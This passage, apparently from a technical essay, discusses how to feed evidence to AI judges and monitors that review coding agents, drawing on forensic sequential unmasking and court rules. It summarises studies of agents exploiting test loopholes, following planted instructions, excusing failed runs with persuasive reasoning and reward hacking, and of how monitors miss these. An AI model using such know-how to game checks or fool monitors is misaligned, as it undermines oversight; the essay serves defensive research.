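Item 7 is the clearest case for removal. The line is separate from the evidence, so a developer can delete it without changing anything else, and Gupta and colleagues showed that such lines can change verdicts. Removing every harmless detail is less worthwhile. Unrelated explanations barely affected most judges' performance on requests to a chatbot, and the same explanations made little difference when Alloula and colleagues had the judges assess the chatbot's replies.

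The AI judge should not see the cheaper judge's score of 2 out of 5 if the cheaper judge saw only the patch and the log. But if the cheaper judge ran the program and found that pressing the button twice within a tenth of a second still produces two charges, the AI judge should receive that observation without the score, because it can test the observation itself.

Companies that run monitors treat the agent's explanation differently, since Anthropic removes such text and OpenAI keeps it. The developer can remove the claim of full testing, but a sentence explaining that the shop creates the order number before the first press could keep the judge from misunderstanding the patch. There is more reason to withhold the whole explanation if the verdict will serve as a reward in training. For a single review, the developer could also show the judge the explanation only after a first verdict.

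The developer should put whatever it withholds into a record that the AI judge can't open. An engineer can then put an item back, rerun the case and find out whether removing it changed the verdict. American courts keep a similar record. When a trial judge excludes evidence, the party who offered it must normally make its substance known to the court, so that an appeal court can later consider whether the ruling was wrong.

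## Controlling the order in which a judge sees information

It is still disputed whether the AI judge should see the agent's explanation and the cheaper judge's score, which may be useful but may also bias its verdict. Forensic laboratories have a similar difficulty with a suspect's fingerprint. An examiner must eventually compare it with the print from the crime scene, but seeing it too early may affect how the examiner reads a smudged crime scene print. Some laboratories therefore control when the examiner sees the suspect's print.

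### Sequential unmasking

Krane, Ford and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, set out the method for DNA analysis. A crime-scene sample may be damaged or contain DNA from several people, so the analyst has to decide which genetic markers are really there. Someone who already knows the suspect's markers may find them in an unclear result. The procedure therefore works from the sample towards the suspect:

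1. The analyst studies the crime-scene sample alone and records its markers, the likely number of contributors and the chance that the test missed something.
2. The analyst writes down which markers would include or exclude a person as a contributor.
3. The analyst sees the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim, and updates the record.
4. The laboratory calculates how common the remaining possible profiles are in the population.
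5. The analyst sees the suspect's profile and makes the comparison.

A case manager, who knows the facts of the case, decides what to test and keeps the rest of the file from the analyst.

The 2008 version let examiners revise their first reading freely if they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that a record makes bias easier to see but does not prevent it. Their stricter version, linear sequential unmasking, limits revisions. A laboratory might cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first reading but not delete from it. It might also have examiners state their confidence at the start, and require a second examiner's blind review before anyone reverses a confident finding.

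The method also depends on whether information is task-relevant, meaning that the examiner needs it for the examination. A confession may be strong evidence of guilt, but the examiner doesn't need it to compare fingerprints. If it sways the examiner towards a match, the jury will hear the confession and then a fingerprint result that partly reflects it. The case manager should therefore withhold the confession altogether. The suspect's print is task-relevant, so the examiner sees it, but late. Controlling the order can't help when the trace itself contains the biasing information, such as a threat in a handwriting sample. A comment planted in a code patch poses the same problem for an AI judge.

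In 2021, Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended the method to fields that don't involve side-by-side comparisons, such as pathology. Their version orders information by its biasing power, objectivity and relevance. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a worksheet with ratings from 1 to 5. It rates another examiner's conclusion about the same material 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance. The closest equivalent to that conclusion in the case file is an earlier judge's score.

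### Experiments on forensic examiners

The best-known error of this kind involved Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. FBI examiners said they were "100%" certain that he had left a fingerprint connected with the Madrid train bombings, but they were wrong. According to Quigley-McBride and colleagues, the examiners studied his print alongside the one from the scene and knew that he was on a watch list, and the colleagues who verified the match knew the first conclusion.

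The early experiments were small. In 1984, Larry Miller gave three forged cheques to 12 trained handwriting examiners, four of whom had qualified as court experts. Six examiners received handwriting samples from one suspect, along with potentially biasing information about the case. Four of them wrongly identified the suspect, one was undecided and one was right. The other six received samples from three suspects without the biasing information, and all six correctly ruled out all three suspects. Because the groups also differed in the number of suspects, the information may not explain the whole difference in results.

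One fingerprint study from 2006 tested five experts, and another tested six. In the larger study, the experts changed 6 of 48 earlier decisions (12.5%), five of them away from a match. A different study, cited by Quigley-McBride and colleagues, found that experts who saw the same prints twice changed their conclusions 10% of the time. The two studies used different prints, so the comparison is rough, but 6 changes in 48 are weak evidence of bias on their own. Another experiment found that context had no effect on how 48 forensic science students read fingerprints, and one with 180 mental health experts found no significant bias.

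Brent Ostrum, a Canadian document examiner, cited these mixed results to argue that research should come before reform. Krane and colleagues replied that the method costs almost nothing and that people who deny the danger should have to prove their case. Later research has strengthened Krane and colleagues' position. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, people judged two faces more alike when the pair had a high similarity score that supposedly came from a computer but was actually random.

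There is evidence that context can sway examiners, but whether a better order protects them is a separate question. Dror, Wolf and colleagues (2022) tested order directly in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*. They sent four gunshot cases to 252 people who work in death investigation. Everyone saw the same autopsy photographs, with a background story and scene photographs that suggested either suicide or homicide. Some saw the autopsy first and others saw the background first, and everyone gave an opinion after each stage. The table adds up the final opinions across the four cases.

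| Background suggested | Final opinions that agreed, autopsy seen first | Final opinions that agreed, background seen first |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 94 of 138 (68%) | 59 of 132 (45%) |
| Homicide | 99 of 124 (80%) | 82 of 140 (59%) |

Participants who saw the autopsy first ended up agreeing with the background more often, probably because they saw the background last. In the group that later read the suicide stories, only 18 of 143 opinions based on the autopsy alone were for suicide. Changing their minds was not necessarily a mistake. In one case, the suicide story had police lose sight of an armed woman and then hear a single shot, while the homicide story had officers open fire on her. A sensible investigator would use that information. Many participants also left questions unanswered, but the result still suggests that the right order alone won't protect the final opinion. The main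 benefit of seeing the autopsy first is a record of what the examiner thought before reading the background, which someone can use to question the change.

### Split trials

Courts also control order by splitting a trial into stages, which lawyers call bifurcation. In American death penalty cases, the jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty. It hears sentencing evidence, such as the defendant's criminal record or the crime's effect on the victim's family, only after a conviction. In civil cases, Rule 42(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a federal court order separate trials for several reasons, including to avoid prejudice. Jurors can then decide whether a driver was at fault before they hear about the plaintiff's years of painful surgery. In Johnny Lynn Old Chief's case, the court could similarly have had the jury decide the assault charge before it learned of his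 earlier conviction.

A split trial is stricter than sequential unmasking because jurors can't go back and change the verdict on guilt after hearing the evidence about punishment. That restriction suits information that shouldn't affect the earlier decision, but not relevant information such as a suspect's fingerprint or an explanation that might reveal a mistake in the first verdict. The separation can also be incomplete. Lawyers in death penalty cases question potential jurors about their views on execution, so the jurors know a death sentence is possible before they hear any evidence.

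Order matters within a stage too. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, recommends that jurors listen to an unclear recording before they see a transcript, because people tend to hear the words they have just read.

### A procedure with two verdicts

A developer can adapt the forensic method for an AI judge as follows:

1. The software gives the judge the core file, which contains the task, the patch and the test log.
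2. The judge returns a verdict, its reasons, the probability of a defect, and a list of findings that would change its mind.
3. The software stores this answer where the judge can't edit it.
4. The software reveals one disputed item, and the judge gives a second verdict.
5. If the verdict changes, the judge must cite evidence for the change that someone can check without relying on the disputed item.
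6. A separate reviewer, which may be a program or another AI judge, checks that evidence. If it supports the change, the second verdict stands. Otherwise the first one does, or the case goes to a person.

The list of findings in step 2 corresponds to the DNA analyst's list of markers. The list makes it harder for the judge to invent a new standard after learning which answer the disputed item favours.

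Step 6 is needed because judges often don't mention what influenced them. Marioriyad and colleagues found that commercial models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini disclosed these influences less than open-weight models did. Requiring a citation would not be enough, since Brown and colleagues' evidence checklist barely reduced harmful flips. The reviewer should see the core file and the cited evidence but not the disputed item, like a blind second examiner in a laboratory.

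Suppose the AI judge first rejects the shop's patch. The patch blocks a second request with the same order number, and the judge assumes that each press of the button creates a new number. The software then reveals the agent's explanation, in which the agent says that the shop creates the number when the payment page opens. The judge finds the line of code that does this and accepts the patch. The reviewer can read the same line, so it allows the new verdict. The agent also claims that the patch is "fully tested", but that claim couldn't justify a new verdict because it gives the reviewer nothing to check beyond the test log.

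The software reveals the earlier score of 2 out of 5 last, because it is more likely to bias the judge and less likely to help. If the judge now changes its verdict and rejects the patch because "a previous review found serious problems", the reviewer refuses the new verdict. But the low score might also make the judge look again and notice that the patch checks for an existing order before the first request has finished saving, so two very quick presses could charge the customer twice. The judge can write a test for this, and if the test produces two charges, the rejection should stand. The procedure keeps corrections that come from better investigation, but loses those in which the judge was right to defer to a source it couldn't check.

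### Locking the evidence first

In their experiment with labelled summaries, Tapwal and colleagues also tested a related method called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of two summaries, supporting each note with quotations. It cannot then change the notes, and must score the summaries from them alone before naming a winner.

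When the researchers replaced false labels with true ones, judges using this method changed 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with at least 76% under the simple prompt. A prompt that listed the same four criteria but did not fix any notes hardly helped, and judges using it changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts.

Part of the improvement comes from ties, because a judge that nearly always answers "tie" has few preferences to reverse. Most of the paired summaries were paraphrases of each other, and two human annotators each called more than 90 of 100 sampled pairs a tie. Without labels, judges using Proof-Before-Preference declared a tie 82% to 94% of the time, while those using the simple prompt never did. But frequent ties without labels do not explain the whole improvement. With the criteria prompt, Gemma 2 9B declared 840 ties in 1,000 pairs without labels and only 215 with true labels.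 With Proof-Before-Preference, it declared 937 ties without labels and 925 with true labels.

The experiment differs from the procedure with two verdicts because the judges could see the labels while they wrote their notes, so the first stage was not blind. Correcting the labels may also have changed some verdicts. With the simple prompt, Mistral 7B chose the first summary in all 1,000 pairs under the false labels, and again when it saw only the true labels. Yet it changed 76% of its verdicts when the true labels followed the false ones. Because most pairs had no clear winner, the results can't show whether fixed notes would also prevent a judge from correcting a real mistake.

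### Challenging a judge after its verdict

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested whether arguing with a judge after it has decided changes its verdict. Two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, each compared 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. Arguing for the answer the judge had rejected changed 49%. Appeals to experts who disagreed were the most effective, changing 74%.

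In a second version of the test, the challenge argued for an answer chosen without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half of the challenges supported what the judge had already said. Only 19.4% of the verdicts changed, and they did not move towards the recommended answer overall. The published figures imply that judges reversed themselves about 18% of the time when the challenge opposed their verdict and 21% when it supported it. The judges may have taken any challenge as a sign that they were wrong, whatever it recommended. It is unclear why opposing challenges had so much less effect here than in the main test, where the figure was 49%.

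People had also judged 86 of the pairs, so the researchers could tell which changes were harmful. In the main test, judges abandoned 45% of the verdicts that agreed with people's preferences and 54% of those that disagreed. Judges were therefore only 1.2 times as likely to change a wrong verdict as a right one. Since 68% of the first verdicts were right, 64% of the changes were harmful, and accepting all of them would lower accuracy to about 55%. A reviewer who accepted half of the helpful changes and a tenth of the harmful ones would raise accuracy to about 74%. Those two shares are invented to illustrate how much accuracy depends on the rule for accepting changes.

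Dutta and Moharir suggest such a rule, requiring a judge to identify a substantive error before changing its preference, but they did not test it. Their results count against copying the forensic rule about confidence. The judges rated their confidence between 70 and 100 in every case, so the ratings could not be used to identify fragile verdicts. Disagreement between the two judges was more informative. The reversal rate was 43% where they had initially agreed and 75% on the 17 pairs where they had not. A developer could therefore reserve the strictest review for cases on which independent judges agree, since a reversal there needs more explanation.

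Neither study tested the whole procedure, in which a judge decides without the disputed context, then sees that context, and any change in the decision is checked against the evidence. The studies support parts of the procedure, but its effect on accuracy is unknown.

### Costs and the choice of a fresh start

The procedure takes more computation. Judging 10,000 patches once requires 10,000 calls to a model. Judging them again after revealing the explanation, and again after revealing the score, raises that to 30,000, not counting any reviews. A developer could reduce the number of calls by leaving out the score, or by revealing the explanation only when the first verdict is a rejection. The extra calls also add delay, which matters more for a monitor that must approve a command before an agent can run it.

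A judge that continues in the same conversation also sees its first verdict and may defend it, even when the new information exposes a mistake. In Suttle and Lillis's legal experiment, however, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reversed its decision far more often when the prompt included its earlier answer. A developer therefore can't assume that seeing the first verdict will make a judge more likely to keep it or more likely to change it.

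A fresh instance of the model avoids both problems if it receives the core file and the disputed item but not the first verdict. The software then compares the two answers. But the second instance can't explain why it disagrees with a verdict it never saw, and some disagreements will be ordinary variation between runs, so the reviewer would have to check both sets of reasons against the file. A compromise is to give the fresh instance the first judge's notes without its verdict. If the notes list only faults, though, the verdict would be easy to guess. Neither Tapwal and colleagues nor Dutta and Moharir compared a fresh instance with a continued conversation, so a developer would need to try both on patches of known quality.

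## What AI judges and monitors must still be shown

A developer can also withhold too much. Suppose the shop's developer tidies the case file and leaves out the code that creates order numbers. The AI judge then cannot tell whether the patch works, and neither a better model nor a better prompt would help.

### Why skill cannot replace missing evidence

Suppose two online shops receive the same patch to prevent double charges, which rejects a second request with the same order number. Shop A creates the number when the payment page opens, so pressing the button twice sends the same number and the patch prevents the second charge. Shop B creates a new number at every press, so the patch doesn't prevent the second charge. The agent's test sends the same number twice and passes in both shops. A judge that sees only the task, the patch and the test log receives the same prompt in both cases,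 even though the patch works only in Shop A.

The judge's verdict may vary between runs, but the chance of acceptance must be the same for both shops. If 70% of shops work like Shop A, the judge does best by accepting every such patch, which makes it right 70% of the time. It might infer that figure from general knowledge about online shops, but not which kind of shop this is. Showing the judge the line of code that creates the number would raise its highest possible accuracy from 70% to 100%.

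This limit follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Let $W$ be whether the patch works, $X$ what the judge sees and $V$ its verdict. If $V$ depends on $W$ only through $X$, then

$$I(W;V)\le I(W;X),$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. A larger model, longer reasoning or a vote among ten judges may bring the left side closer to the right, but cannot raise the right side. A judge with tools can do so by opening another file, because that adds to $X$.

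Deleting a field from the prompt can remove useful information but never add any, so it helps only when the judge would have misused the field.

In the test from *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), an agent at a simulated customer-support desk follows a correct script, and a program then introduces one fault, such as issuing a refund without checking that the customer qualifies. Four of the six kinds of fault are designed to leave the agent's final reply unchanged. A small open model given only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

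The model needed to see the evidence, but seeing it was not always enough. When it saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, it flagged runs with hidden faults 69 percentage points more often than correct runs, instead of 100 points more often. Even when told to check each step, it caught only 9 of 50 replies that contained an invented promise, although the promise was visible.

### Judging with and without the source

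Kumar and colleagues used public datasets to measure the effect of missing evidence. In one of their examples, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give the cost. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in any of three runs. With the passages in its prompt, the same judge found that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

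In a larger test, three judges decided whether 1,100 claims were correct, with and without the documents the claims were based on. Kumar and colleagues scored them by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The best judge scored 0.587 without the documents, while the worst scored 0.775 with them. The three scores without documents differed by only 0.022, even though the most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

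An AI judge struggles to check a claim against a document it hasn't seen. The comparison shows that a developer with a limited budget should supply the source before paying for a stronger model. A newer model might do better without the source if its training data included the facts, but that data wouldn't include the contents of a private document. Supplying the source doesn't guarantee that the judge will use it, and on summaries of long documents doing so raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700.

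### A correct answer that misleads

Many evaluation pipelines store a correct reference answer for each task, and developers might expect it to substitute well for the source. Kumar and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, using news summaries in which human annotators had marked the faulty sentences.

| Shown with the summary | Correct sentences flagged | Flagged sentences that were faulty | Balanced accuracy |
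|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 54.4% | 0.565 |
| The article | 31% | 73.9% | 0.769 |
| A reference summary | 85% | 53.5% | 0.552 |
| The article and a reference summary | 70% | 57.9% | 0.618 |

Showing the judge the article raised precision (third column) by 19.5 points, but adding a correct reference summary removed 16 of those points, or 82%. Kumar and colleagues think comparing two short summaries was easier for the judge than searching the article. Two good summaries can include different facts, so the judge then flagged true sentences only because the reference did not mention them.

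The result reversed when each question had one correct answer. The reference alone then gave a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for the source material. A code patch is more like a summary, because programmers can fix the same bug in several ways. An AI judge that sees an engineer's fix beside the agent's patch might reject the patch for being different. A test that presses the button twice avoids this problem because any correct fix will pass it.

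The judge also needed little of the source to find errors. On 166 answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues gave it only the three source sentences most similar to each claim, about 11% of the text. It found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the whole source. However, false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, above the limit the researchers had set as acceptable. Giving the judge everything except those sentences nearly tripled the false complaints. Selecting by similarity may work less well for code, because the line that creates the shop's order number could be in a different file from the patch and share few words with it.

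A plausible but wrong source made the judge more likely to report errors, whether or not they were real. When the researchers substituted passages from another question, the judge caught 76% of the real errors instead of 61%, but its false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. A developer who counted only the errors caught could therefore conclude that a retrieval system had improved the judge even when it found the wrong file.

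### Feedback from an uninformed judge

A poor verdict does more damage when another model acts on it. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues had two models write 1,080 responses to requests with checkable requirements, such as a maximum length. A judge criticised each response, the model that wrote it then revised it, and a program counted how many requirements the revision met. The uninformed judge saw only the response, not the request or its requirements.

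The responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. They met 70% after the models revised them using the uninformed judge's feedback, and 87% when the models were simply told to revise. The models fixed about as many failures with the feedback (90) as without it (98), but the feedback led them to break 331 requirements they had already met, compared with 56 without it. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of the 331, and the other 146 were side effects of changes made for other reasons.

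Few developers would hide the whole request from a judge, so a more realistic version showed the judge the user's request but not the requirements, as if those were in a separate policy. On a sample of 300 responses, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. Giving the judge everything was only slightly better than the bare instruction to revise (88% versus 87%). On arithmetic problems, the bare instruction did the most harm, reducing correct solutions from 88% to 69%, while the uninformed judge's feedback reduced them to 85%. Uninformed feedback is therefore not always worse than revising without feedback, but it can turn a good draft into a bad one.

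Kumar and colleagues wrote down their predictions before most of these experiments, and only 32 of the 81 they tested met the bar they had set. Many of the failures were numerical predictions derived from their theory. The large gap between judges given the source and judges without it held up across datasets and does not depend on that theory. They recorded the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm the dates. All three authors work for Hosho, a company in the field.

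### Reasoning that exposes misconduct

Few developers would object to showing source documents, but whether to show the agent's account of its own work is a harder question. That account includes the reasoning the agent writes before it acts, which researchers call its chain of thought, and the explanations it gives to the user. According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models that exploit a flaw in a task, manipulate data or follow a planted instruction often write openly in their reasoning that they are doing so, which is evidence that a monitor misses if it never reads the reasoning.

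*Terminal Wrench* (2026) measured the loss on runs in which agents had passed a task's tests by exploiting a loophole. GPT-5.4, acting as the monitor, rated how suspicious these runs and 2,352 legitimate runs were. One measure was the AUC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen exploit as more suspicious than a randomly chosen legitimate run. The other was the share of exploits caught when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of the legitimate runs.

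| What the monitor saw | AUC | Exploits caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, commentary, actions and results | 0.97 | 82% |
| Actions and results only | 0.92 | 44% |

The AUC fell only slightly, but the catch rate nearly halved, and the catch rate matters more to a developer who has to keep false alarms rare. The 44% is a rough figure, though. The average score for legitimate runs is identical in both conditions, which suggests that the researchers removed the commentary only from the exploits. A monitor that never saw any commentary would need its own threshold.

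*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that pass their internal signals through the same layers several times. Monitors that saw only the final answers did much worse than monitors that saw the reasoning, whether or not the latter also saw the rest of the messages. In some tasks, the prompt contained a cue that could influence the answer. The published examples show reasoning that connects the cue to the answer, followed by a short answer that doesn't mention the cue. These are selected illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

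Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, worked out how much reasoning could help in principle. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the agent's reasoning and $Y$ the trait the monitor looks for, such as cheating on a test. If $\delta$ is the accuracy that an ideal monitor gains from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt, then

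$$0\le\delta\le\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

The term on the right measures how much the reasoning reveals about the trait beyond what the prompt reveals. Reasoning unconnected to the agent's output cannot help. Even closely connected reasoning may not help, because it might explain how the agent chose its variable names and reveal nothing about cheating.

Their model also assumes that the trait depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor with access to the output would gain nothing from the reasoning. Real monitors do gain from it, probably because reading a sentence that describes a shortcut is easier than working out what forty commands do together. Reasoning can also provide evidence about intention, which the commands may leave unclear. For example, an agent that deletes a folder by mistake may run the same command as one that deletes it to hide a failure.

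*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that access to an agent's reasoning is valuable only if the particular monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour. Anwar and colleagues also found that reasoning can become less revealing during training even when the training does not reward concealment. Developers should therefore repeat the comparison of monitoring with and without the reasoning for each new version of the agent.

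Some misconduct leaves too little evidence even in a full transcript. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model received the task, the transcript and the recorded outcome, and had to identify runs that got their score by cheating. It missed 65% of the cheating runs and wrongly accused 62.5% of the honest ones. The researchers conclude that the transcript does not contain enough information. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model with no useful information would flag both groups about equally often, and this one flagged honest runs more often. Something in these transcripts may have misled it, or the small sample may be unusual. To determine the true labels, the researchers also used other evidence, including the grading program's code and records of how the score was produced.

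### Reasoning that excuses it

An agent's account can also make bad work look good. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) kept the agents' actions and screenshots fixed and changed only their written reasoning. This raised the acceptance rate for failed runs by 20 to 30 percentage points for two of the judges. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) found that weak judges often overrated wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning. Strong judges used the reasoning more selectively, but good-quality reasoning that led to a wrong answer could still mislead them.

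These findings help explain why Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its monitor while OpenAI's monitor reads the agent's reasoning. A monitor that approves single commands can get much of what it needs from the user's messages and the command itself. In a long transcript, an open statement of intent may be the clearest sign of misconduct. Both designs can be reasonable, but neither company has published a comparison of them on the same runs.

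### False assurances about code

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how AI judges respond when assurances about the work come from another program instead of the agent. The judges audited short C and C++ functions, some with a known security fault and others with the fault repaired. They also received notes from a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. Some notes on faulty functions falsely reported that a missing safety check was present, and some notes on repaired functions falsely reported that an existing check was missing. Liu and Gao compared each kind of false note with true notes about the same operations.

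DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model caught 75% of the faulty functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances. In a later test of seven other models, false assurances significantly reduced detection in four, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it.

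An alarm gives an auditor something to look for, while an assurance makes a search seem unnecessary. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. It could have detected more of the false assurances, since it rejected 76% of them, and 79% of the false alarms, when Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim in a separate call. But proving that a check is absent is somewhat harder than finding one that exists, so the failure to look may not explain the whole difference. Some models also didn't follow this pattern. Alibaba's qwen-plus disputed false assurances more often than false alarms, and another model flagged so many functions as faulty that neither kind of false note changed its verdicts much.

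Instructions in the auditor's prompt did not reliably improve detection. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection from 64% to 82% on the first set of functions, but only from 38% to 45% on new ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Deleting all the assurances did not improve detection where they had been false, and lowered it by 10 points where they had been true.

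The best remedy was to check each claim in a separate call, then show the auditor which claims the code supported and which it contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy when the notes were true. The gain for qwen-plus was 6 points, which could have been due to chance. In an earlier trial on deepseek-chat, listing the contradicted claims brought a gain of 13 points, compared with 6 for silently removing them. With about 100 functions, that difference is uncertain, but an auditor may benefit from knowing that an assurance was false.

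The checking call is itself biased against warnings. It rejected 45% of the true warnings but only 2% of the true assurances. A developer should therefore be wary of letting it dismiss warnings. Checking assurances is more useful, since an auditor would otherwise tend to accept them.

### Judging one's own work

A coding agent can also vouch for its own patch if the developer asks it to review what it has just written. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models and found that they often rated an action as safer or more correct when they had just taken it themselves than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation.

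In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote code patches and rated how likely each was to be correct. When it rated them in a new conversation, the AUC for separating working patches from faulty ones was 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when GPT-5 was asked for the rating in a follow-up question, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same response. The ratings of faulty patches rose most. In another experiment, models followed a planted instruction and wrote insecure code. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve this code when they reviewed it as their own earlier work.

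Stating who wrote the patch had little effect. Each model's average rating usually moved by less than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. The bias came mainly from the position of the patch in the conversation, so removing the author's name would not prevent it. More room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias in Claude Sonnet 4, the only model tested for this.

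Standard tests can miss this problem because they often use a fixed set of patches from other sources. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer who relied on such a test would expect the same performance when the model reviewed its own work, and would probably set the wrong threshold for approval.

The developer can fix this by copying the task, the patch and the evidence into a new conversation and asking for the review there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, which can reuse computation from the original conversation. The same model may still be a good reviewer, because Anwar and colleagues show that a monitor built from the agent's own model has an advantage in predicting what the agent's reasoning will lead to. The monitor needs the agent's transcript, but should receive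 it as material to review and not as its own messages in a conversation.

### The rule of completeness

Selecting only part of an agent's account creates another risk, because the excerpt may be misleading. In American federal courts, Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses this problem. If one side introduces part of a statement, the other side may require the introduction of any other part that in fairness the jury should consider at the same time. For example, if a prosecutor reads out "I took the car", the defence can insist on the next words, "because my sister said I could". Since 2023, this has applied even if the rest would otherwise be inadmissible as hearsay. The rule also covers separate statements if fairness requires them.

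Any excerpt shown to an AI judge or monitor should include the text that qualifies it and the action that followed. An agent fixing the shop's code might write, "I could delete the failing test", and then, "but that would hide the bug, so I'll change the code". If a filter forwarded only suspicious sentences, this agent would look dishonest. A filter that forwards only test results could make an agent's work look better than it is, by passing on "36 tests passed" without the next line, which reports that the program skipped three others.

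In court, the opposing party usually knows what an excerpt leaves out and has a reason to object. AI judges are poor at noticing omissions, even when they have the full record. Fox and colleagues gave AI judges the transcript of a medical consultation and two versions of a note, one complete and one with an error, and had them score each version separately. The eight judge designs scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered information, but in only 50% to 63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%.

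Listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note helped, but not enough. One version of this method detected 25% of notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of complete notes. Another detected 37%, with false alarms on 6.2%. Shah and colleagues also gave their judges a way to report that the record of replaced documents conflicted with the documents themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported a conflict in 14 of the 24 cases where the record was wrong, but the other three judges rarely or never did.

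The software should therefore apply the rule of completeness before sending the judge anything. A developer could require every excerpt to include the whole message it came from, along with the next command and its result. The results on source documents suggest that the judge does not need the entire transcript, as long as the selection includes the relevant lines.

### Directing the search without proving the point

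Courts sometimes admit a statement for only one purpose. A detective might repeat an anonymous tip to explain why she searched a garage, but the jury is not allowed to treat the tip as proof that the goods inside were stolen. The judge has to rely on a limiting instruction to prevent that second use, and experiments on people show mixed results on whether such instructions work.

Software can enforce the separation. A developer could have one model read the agent's explanation and turn each claim into a neutral question. A second model, which never sees the explanation, would answer the questions from the code and the test log. The AI judge would then receive the answers and the evidence for them, but not the explanation.

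In the shop's case, the claim that the change is "fully tested" becomes the question "Does any test send a second request before the first has finished?" The second model can search the tests and report that none does. Wording it as "Confirm that the tests cover two quick presses" would pass the agent's assurance on to the model that is supposed to check it. If the agent mentions where the shop creates its order numbers, the question should be "Where does the shop create its order numbers?", without the agent's answer.

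Liu and Gao's separate check is the closest tested equivalent. Because their auditor still saw the original notes, their results support checking assurances separately but not the whole procedure. Withholding the explanation until the judge reaches a first verdict would take fewer resources, but the judge could still be persuaded afterwards. In Liu and Gao's experiment, showing the notes only after a first verdict helped the auditor use true notes but did little to protect it from false assurances.

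A monitor cannot use the files to check some explanations, such as an agent's claim that the user approved a risky command in a meeting. Under this procedure, the monitor would disregard the claim even if it were true, so it should refer such a case to the user instead of treating the missing evidence as proof of misconduct.

Admissions of misconduct should be treated differently from excuses, much as hearsay law distinguishes between damaging and helpful statements. A prosecutor can generally use a defendant's earlier confession, but the defendant usually cannot introduce an earlier denial to prove innocence. Similarly, a monitor could block a command or start an investigation based on an agent's admission, but give the agent's excuses no weight until other evidence supports them. An admission can still be mistaken or taken out of context, so it should not decide the verdict alone. The monitor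 would need to see the complete passage, including anything that suggests the agent changed its mind.

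## Training reward models and judges to be unaffected by irrelevant information

Besides removing a field from an AI judge's input or adding an instruction, a developer can train the judge itself on examples where irrelevant features don't change the correct verdict. This training matters most when the judge's scores serve as rewards, because the model being trained will learn to produce whatever raises its scores, whereas a judge used only for grading will just misjudge some answers.

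### What a biased reward teaches

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a known bias to a reward and watched a model exploit it. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on following instructions and answering health questions. One AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, and another added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a chosen feature, such as self-praise. This bonus was large, since they counted a rubric score above 0.5 as success.

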